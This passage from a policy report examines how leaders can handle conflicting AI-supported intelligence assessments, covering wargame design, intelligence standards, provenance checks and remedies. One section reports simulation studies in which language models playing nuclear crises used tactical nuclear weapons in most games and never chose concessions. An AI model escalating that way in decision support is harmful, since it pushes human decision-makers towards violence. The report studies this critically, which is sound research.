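Random assignment supports a claim such as "provenance notes made these teams check more often" much more strongly than a claim such as "30 percent of ministers defer to AI". League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that games give players a strong bias towards action that real life lacks. Players who have given up a day for a crisis exercise may want to call an alert. That would raise the number of alerts in every condition, but the difference between conditions could remain, as long as some teams in each condition did not call one.

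*Wargaming for International Relations Research* uses the term "ecological validity" for the realism that sets wargames apart from surveys. Rautenbach also cites scholars who found that people in wargames behave more like their real counterparts. In the minister's exercise, the deadline, the colleagues and the need to sign an order would create this resemblance, but the exercise would not reproduce the fear of starting a war.

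The exercise is also limited because every team reads the same two papers. The experiment would have 168 teams but only one attack paper, so a single vivid sentence about field hospitals might explain the whole result. The organisers could reduce this risk by writing several crises, such as a naval blockade and a cyberattack, and dividing the teams among them. If provenance notes had the same effect in every crisis, the result would be less likely to depend on one sentence.

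The organisation that pays for an exercise can also influence its result. An article in Lawfare warns that games may drift towards outcomes that justify a sponsor's programme. An agency that built the image-recognition model, for example, might prefer to hear that ministers trust it. The organisers can publish their measures and main comparison before the first session, so that they cannot later choose the result that pleases the sponsor.

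A review on the scholarly forum ISSF advises researchers against using wargames where real-world data are readily available. For example, a service could count from its own records how often its officials ask about the sources of routine AI-supported reports. The exercise is more useful for the rare case in which two such reports conflict during a crisis.

### Can language models replace the players?

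Finding 840 players is slow and expensive, while a language model can play hundreds of games in hours. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the Hoover game, running 80 games for each set-up, and compared the models' choices with those of the human experts.

Encouragingly, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same overall pattern as the humans, responding to China's behaviour but not significantly to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. GPT-3.5 also responded to the training. If models could reliably predict which changes affect human teams, organisers could use them to choose the most promising conditions. But two of the three human results were findings of no effect, which are easy to match.

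The agreement was weaker for individual actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for 10 and 9. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for human players. "About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and with 48 human teams even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance.

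Members of the simulated teams also made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers instructed the model to have them discuss the problem until they reached agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Descriptions of the players had no significant effect. A team of "strict pacifists" made much the same choices as a team of "aggressive sociopaths". Researchers could learn little from such players in an exercise that measures dissent and compares officers with civilians.

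All three models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable ones to hold better discussions. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) shows that newer models have different problems as substitutes. In his simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

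GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of other features of those scenarios. The minister's exercise also has a deadline, at 15:00. If simulated ministers called more alerts as the deadline approached, the organisers could not assume that human ministers would do the same.

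League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got contrary results. In their game, two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute, and the models playing them set their own goals. The states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons, both states again found ways out of the crisis. Nuclear use occurred only in a third version, which gave that state the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

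The researchers suggest that the escalation comes from the goals a game sets, not from the models' own tendencies. They also admit that three versions with a few runs each cannot settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways; one was that their players could write any move, while his chose from a list. They don't know which difference mattered, and they propose testing both in a few hundred runs of a single model.

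The Hoover simulations suggest that the goals given to a model affect its decisions, but that the effect is hard to predict. The president's priorities in the game were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding them to the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. With GPT-4, it only made some of the orders to hold fire less frequent.

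Models can be more aggressive than humans in one exercise and less aggressive in another. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones. The National Security Institute adapted the same scenario and changed the instructions for its one Taiwan game, in which the human team was more aggressive than GPT-4. The people playing China also heard some of the human team's discussions. Organisers can't use either result as a general correction to a model's answers.

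Running more games doesn't solve this. League and Dawson compare it to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A hundred weighings give a precise figure that is still wrong. Only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the bias, and Payne likewise argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. No human results exist yet for conflicting AI assessments, so people would have to play first.

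Panda and Reddie object more fundamentally that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error". League and Dawson agree that such games reveal much more about models than about how humans would fight, but they want the definition of a wargame to include machine decision-makers because they expect people and AI to make future decisions together. The dispute matters little for the minister's exercise, which studies whether humans defer to machines. A model's acceptance of a machine-written paper would not show whether they do. But if her staff asked a third model which of the two papers to believe, both its answer and their response would be worth studying.

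Models can still help to run an exercise. The organisers could ask one to judge the background file and papers several hundred times, to check whether some phrase gives away the truth. A model could also play the neighbouring state after 15:00. In the National Security Institute's Arctic game, ChatGPT played Russia, and its moves forced the NATO officers into difficult trade-offs. But it rarely explained why it chose one action over another, which participants said made Russia's intentions hard to interpret. That would be a serious weakness in an exercise about judging intentions.

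### Small exercises or large experiments?

Many professional wargamers would object to counting deference across 168 teams. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College argue that people who look for quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstand the method. They compare criticising a wargame for lacking data to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They value wargames for the discussions among players and for what people do when something unexpected happens.

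Small exercises have influenced policy and military planning. According to Rautenbach, a single American game in 1983, Proud Prophet, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said that the Naval War College's games before the Second World War had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was looking back after a victory, which may have affected his judgment. These examples show that games can prepare and persuade people, but not how often games persuade them of something false.

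A small exercise can also reveal responses that nobody thought to measure. One minister might phone her counterpart across the border. Another might order a quiet partial alert and let each department believe the minister had accepted its assessment. An experiment with a fixed list of actions would miss both responses or record them as "other". Organisers need earlier exercises of this kind to know which responses to put on the list.

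An exploratory exercise can show what ministers might do, but finding out whether provenance notes change what they do requires an experimental comparison. If one team reads the notes and checks the photographs, nobody can tell whether it would have checked them anyway. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) write in *Wargaming as a Methodology* that wargaming's guild-like communities have often resisted advances in social science. League and Dawson find that most of the self-described analytic games they have reviewed lack adequate statistics or enough baseline runs.

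Compton and colleagues' strongest argument is mainly about computer models that decide whether a missile sinks a ship. They object that the results look precise but depend on guesses about future weapons. The minister's exercise counts what people ask for and what they order, which organisers can observe directly without modelling a battle. Compton and colleagues' warning about false precision still applies to the conclusions, because a fall in deference from 60 to 30 percent in one scenario does not measure how real governments behave.

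A small number of controlled games is a possible compromise. An article in War on the Rocks, whose author used such games to study how decision-makers respond to the downing of an aircraft, accepts that small samples rule out statistical analysis but argues that they can still reveal trends. They can sometimes reveal slightly more. If all four teams with provenance notes ask whether the papers share a source, and none of the four teams without notes does, a split that extreme would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time. If three teams with notes and one without ask, the difference could easily be due to chance.

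Organisers could therefore begin with eight or ten teams and long debriefs, and use what they learn to rewrite the papers and extend the list of actions. A larger study of individuals could then show which conditions matter most, before anyone tries to recruit 168 teams. Working in this order would avoid wasting officials' scarce time on a badly written drill paper.

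## What helps leaders deal with disagreement between AI analyses?

### Separate papers or one estimate?

American and British intelligence services already have rules for disagreements between analysts, whether or not a machine contributed to them. The American rule is in *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015), issued by ODNI, the office that coordinates the US agencies. Under this rule, analysts should fully consider significant differences, such as those between two agencies, and bring them to the reader's attention. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) sets a similar rule, but analysts should report a difference "where concurrence cannot be achieved". By that wording, the minister should receive separate attack and drill papers only if the two departments have tried to agree and failed.

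The best argument for merging the AI analyses is that the minister has one decision to make and analysts can combine the evidence better than she can. They can work out that an alarm and an all-clear from equally good systems cancel out, whereas a minister who averaged the two would overestimate the danger. The Japanese and German experiments on conflicting AI advice also suggest that seeing the disagreement may not help her much.

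The best argument for separate papers is that a merged figure doesn't show her what she could do about the disagreement. If she knows that one paper relies on photographs and the other on radio traffic, she can send for a photograph of the railhead. A merged figure may also be a compromise both departments were willing to sign, not the result of a calculation. If one office writes the only version she sees, she depends on that office as Captain Rogers depended on his crew.

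The American directive suggests a way to do both. It requires a paper to open with a clear main message based on all its judgements, then give plausible alternatives and the signs that would make them more or less likely. For the minister, that could be a few lines: "An attack is unlikely, at about 25 percent. The defence ministry puts it at 80 percent because it gives more weight to the field hospitals. Ammunition trains at the railhead would make an attack much more likely." She can read this in under a minute, but analysts who understand both papers need time to write it. If they don't have time, giving her the two papers separately is safer than hurriedly averaging them.

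### Standard words for probability

Two analysts can also seem to disagree because they use words differently. Britain and the United States have each set standard meanings for their terms. The British ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and the American ones from the directive.

| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
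| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Suppose a British and an American analyst both put the chance of an attack at 42 percent. The British analyst will write "realistic possibility" and the American "unlikely", and a minister who reads both will see a contradiction where there is none. The terms can also hide a real difference. Two American analysts may both write "likely" when one means 56 percent and the other 79. If the minister would order an alert at 60 percent, only the second estimate supports it.

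PHIA explains that British analysts express probability in words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a number would look too precise. That is reasonable for a single paper, but when two papers conflict, the minister's staff should ask for numerical probabilities, because they cannot combine "likely" with "unlikely".

Both countries also separate likelihood from confidence. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also explain what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. The advice on increasing confidence is the most useful part for a minister who has an hour to decide,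 because it can help her work out what to request.

The American rules followed a serious failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Like some other estimates, it used confidence language without explaining it, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

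Standard terms help only if someone has done the reasoning behind them. A language model can write "likely, with moderate confidence" in official style without having applied the scale for either likelihood or confidence. An analyst had used AI to put the false report about the Chinese ship into the standard format, and the case shows how easily a familiar format can make a bad judgement seem authoritative.

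### Tracing where each paper came from

A provenance check compares the origins of two papers to see whether they count as one piece of evidence or two. For each paper, staff record the original source of every claim, the model and version that processed it, and any earlier report used as input. They then look for entries that the two papers share. They need to trace claims back to the original intercept or photograph, because two reports with different titles may summarise the same one. They also need the name of the underlying model, since a government tool may be a rebranded commercial chatbot.

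American analysts already have to record much of this. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires sourcing information in every distributed version of a covered paper, with some exceptions. This can be citations, descriptions of the sources, or a summary of their strengths and weaknesses. In December 2024, ODNI revised its standard for citing open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercially available material. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, this was the first version with citation requirements for AI, including computer vision and generative models. Federal News Network also reports that the revised standard covers AI-generated reporting.

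British analysts must keep a fully referenced version of each paper for audit, with the main evidence for and against each judgement. They should also record their methods, but the standards let them decide whether to mention these in the paper itself. The use of the same model for both of the minister's papers could therefore be recorded in the files but left out of the papers, and she would learn of it only if someone knew to ask.

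Models with no known link can still make the same mistakes, so a clean provenance record does not prove that two systems are independent. A service can look for hidden overlap by running both systems on old cases and counting how often both are wrong. If each is wrong in 10 percent of cases and they are independent, both should be wrong in about 10 of 1,000 cases. If one copies the other half the time, both should be wrong in about 55. With only 40 old cases, the expected numbers are less than one and about two, which are too close to tell apart.

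These checks are slow if they start only after a crisis has begun. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* notes that an analyst may receive a machine's findings in seconds but wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate or for someone to validate the sources. A minister who must decide by 15:00 can benefit only if the record arrives with the paper. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a department or ally may refuse to name the source that would reveal the overlap.

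Most of the evidence for this remedy is about machines. Measurements of shared errors show why overlap matters, but not whether a leader who learns of it will give the second paper less weight. The provenance notes in the exercise described earlier would test that.

### Telling leaders that AI was used

A label that says "AI contributed to this assessment" might prompt someone to check it, or it might lead a leader to dismiss good work. Suppose that ten of 100 AI-supported papers are wrong. If labels make leaders ignore 30 papers at random, they will avoid three mistakes on average but lose 27 sound papers. If labels instead prompt staff to check those 30 papers, and the checks find every error, leaders will avoid the same three mistakes and keep the 27 sound papers. At 20 minutes per paper, the checks would take ten hours of staff time.

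Existing studies do not show which response is more likely. Everyone in the British tabletop exercise knew that AI was involved. The online workers and cadets responded little to labels, but they had no way to investigate the advice.

Hughes and colleagues argue against labelling every use of AI. When AI plays a minor part, such as helping to corroborate a source, a label may overload the reader with unnecessary information. In other cases, an AI error could invalidate the whole assessment. They want official guidance on when AI use should be labelled, and expect leaders to need more detail if scepticism about AI is widespread.

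One workable threshold would be to label a paper if its conclusion would not hold without the AI's contribution. The attack paper would need a label if an image model had found the field hospitals and no person had looked at the photographs. The drill paper would also need one if its conclusion depended on one machine-translated message that nobody had read in the original language, even though translation may seem a minor step. The label should name the step that matters, for example "Only a machine has translated the key message." Unlike a general warning, this shows the minister's staff what to check, and it still helps when both papers used AI.

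US intelligence agencies do not yet have settled practices for using AI. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was drafting a policy framework and standards. The Cipher Brief lists open questions, including how analysts should distinguish AI-enabled synthesis from human judgement.

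### The Turing Institute's proposals

Hughes and colleagues propose changes to reports, briefings, training and the approval of systems. They carried out their study at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

Their layered reports would have a main text that any reader can follow, with technical details available on request, perhaps in an annex. They suggest this because the officials in their exercise differed widely in expertise. When two reports conflict, the annexes would help only if both used the same measures. The minister could not decide which model to believe about the brigades by comparing an image model's error rate on photographs of vehicles with a language model's score on a translation test.

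They also recommend short, optional expert briefings just before major decisions that depend on AI-based intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat would arrange these, drawing on the government's network of scientific advisers. One briefer who has examined both systems would help a minister with contradictory papers more than two who each defend their own. However, a ten-minute briefing would take a sixth of her hour, and because it is optional, the leaders who most need it may skip it.

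Under one proposal, decision-makers and their staff would receive basic training in how AI works and how services check it, and analysts would practise with the models in simulations. Hughes and colleagues support training leaders by citing evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs. One of their interviewees disagreed, saying that a report has "gone wrong" if it takes any skill to interpret. Both views can be right, because analysts should make a single paper clear, while a leader who has to choose between two conflicting papers needs some idea of what can go wrong with each.

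Skitka's results suggest that training would do more to stop officials from acting on false outputs than to help them notice what a system missed. Brief training could also make some officials trust AI too much. Moderate experience with AI may have had that effect in the nine-country survey, though the survey did not test training.

Accreditation would work at two levels. A central programme would set minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, along with a record of each system's biases. Individual agencies would then decide whether a system suits a specific problem, and the programme would accredit their procedures for doing so. In 2024 the British government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards of this kind.

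Knowing that a system was approved for the specific problem at hand would help the minister more than knowing it had general approval. If both systems have met the minimum standard, their approval doesn't show which one to believe, but it would matter if the image model were approved only for desert terrain. Approval also needs renewing. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data diverged from their training data.

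All these recommendations come from the tabletop exercise and from interviews and focus groups with 30 other participants. The officials asked for expert briefings, and many also asked for better assurance, but Hughes and colleagues did not brief some officials and compare their decisions with those of officials who had no briefing.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A leader can write down her own estimate before she reads the AI analyses. This should weaken anchoring, because she has to think about the problem before she sees another estimate. It also leaves a record she can use to judge how much each analysis changed her view.

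In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of prompt with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and others had to wait for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

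A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In 2022 Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make the task longer.

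The radiologists' results suggest that committing to an answer first can make people more attached to it without helping them recognise bad advice. This fits the earlier evidence that people favour their own estimates. If the minister writes "drill" at 13:55, she may just side with the drill paper at 14:00.

It is probably safer for a leader to privately estimate the probability of an attack than to settle on a verdict, because moving from 30 to 45 percent feels less like admitting a mistake than moving from "drill" to "attack". She could base her first estimate on how many comparable troop movements ended in an attack, which would give her a reason for the figure and a starting point for combining the two AI assessments. These two experiments don't directly support either suggestion, because they did not use conflicting AI advice.

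The method may be more valuable earlier in the process. If analysts in each department record their estimates before they read the other department's paper, later agreement between them is stronger evidence. After they have seen each other's work, nobody can recover their independent views.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Structured analytic methods break an intelligence judgement into fixed steps. In analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, analysts list every plausible explanation and every important piece of evidence. They then mark whether each piece fits each explanation, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Here is a small example for the brigades:

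| Evidence | Attack | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Field hospitals behind the brigades | Fits | Fits, if past drills had them |
| Last year's unit names in radio traffic | Fits, if staged | Fits |
| Ammunition trains at the railhead | Fits | Hard to explain |
| Empty wagons waiting for the tanks | Hard to explain | Fits |

The table shows that each piece of evidence in the minister's two papers fits both explanations, so that evidence does not settle the question. The railhead photograph could settle it. An analyst could reach the same conclusion without a table, but might miss it if she had spent the morning looking for signs of an attack.

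However, the marks do not show how strong each piece of evidence is, and an analyst who lists the unit names and the timetable separately may count one stream of radio traffic twice. Combining probabilities, as in the earlier calculation with two warning systems, accounts for the strength of evidence better but requires error rates that analysts may not have.

Experiments with intelligence analysts have been disappointing. In a study reported in 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (the habit of favouring information that supports an existing belief) was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

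In a 2018 paper on such an experiment, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not. Two statistical corrections worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent. This supports averaging when several analysts have studied the same evidence, but not when each has a different source.

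Testing the method on a single type of problem cannot show that it never helps. A written table might still help a colleague find a mistake, even if it doesn't make the first analyst more accurate, but it takes time to complete. American analysts must assess plausible alternatives, and British analysts should evaluate different hypotheses systematically when uncertainty is high. Neither country's official standards require this method, which leaves room to judge whether it is worth the time.

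### Using AI to argue the other side

An AI system can also challenge the view that a group is about to adopt. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has a programme called REASON to build software that comments on analysts' draft reports. The software is meant to suggest evidence the analysts overlooked and identify strengths and weaknesses in their reasoning, but the analysts still write the judgement.

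Using a language model as a devil's advocate has some experimental support. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI recommendation and had a language model play this role. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against it. Adding the devil's advocate usually did not make the task feel much more demanding. The participants were not officials in a crisis.

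If a model is instructed to always argue against the leading view, the fact that it objects carries no information, because it would have objected to a correct view too. Only the content of the objection can help. The minister's staff can check a specific claim, such as "the field hospitals are in the same places as last year", but not a vague warning, such as "you may be underestimating the threat". A model can produce 20 specific claims in a minute, and checking them may take all afternoon, so the staff should ask for the two that would change the estimate most.

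The challenger also needs to differ from the system it challenges, preferably in the evidence it uses, because language models tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves.

Human challengers have had mixed success, and a persuasive one can mislead a leader. In 1976 a group of outside experts called Team B challenged the CIA's assessments of Soviet military power, and the CIA revised its estimates. Several of Team B's claims about Soviet weapons later turned out to be exaggerated.

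Some designers would stop AI from advising altogether. In *Decision-Forcing Under Generative Coherence*, a set of slides on influence wargames, Atkinson (2026) warns that a language model's fluent account can make people settle on one story too early. In his games, AI develops the scenario and brings out tensions within it, but it may not recommend an action or rank the options, and only a person makes the decision. His evidence is limited to three groups of second-year undergraduates who played a five-round game about business start-ups and reported learning "a little".

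The minister already has two conflicting papers, so a third system that argues against one may just repeat the other. Using the third system to look for an explanation missing from both papers could be more useful. For example, the neighbour may be running a drill that it intends to turn into an attack if nobody responds.

### What fits into an hour

| Remedy | Closest evidence | People tested | Main cost |
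|---|---|---|---|
| Separate papers or one estimate | Experiments with conflicting advice and with averaging | Online workers, other members of the public, intelligence analysts | Analysts' time |
| Provenance checks | Measurements of errors that models share | None | Staff time and secrecy |
| Labels for AI use | Experiments with human and AI advisers | Online workers, the general public, cadets | Checking, or losing sound work |
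| Turing Institute proposals | Requests from officials, not a test of the proposals | None | Leaders' time, and staff to run the schemes |
| Judging first | Experiments with AI advice | Members of the public, veterinary radiologists | Rejecting some good advice |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Experiments with little or no benefit | Intelligence analysts | Analysts' time |
| AI as challenger | An experiment with group decisions | Groups of non-officials | Time to check its objections |

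These experiments tested intelligence analysts, who write assessments, rather than leaders, who choose between them. The strongest evidence about how people respond to assessments they receive comes from participants with much less at stake than a minister.

Several of these remedies have to be in place before the crisis, because nobody can accredit a system, agree on probability terms with an ally or test two models on 1,000 old cases between 14:00 and 15:00. During that hour, the minister can write down a private estimate in two minutes, ask whether the papers share a source or a model, and ask both departments what single piece of evidence would change their minds. If both name the railhead photograph, which takes 20 minutes to arrive, she has to request it by 14:40 to have it by 15:00.
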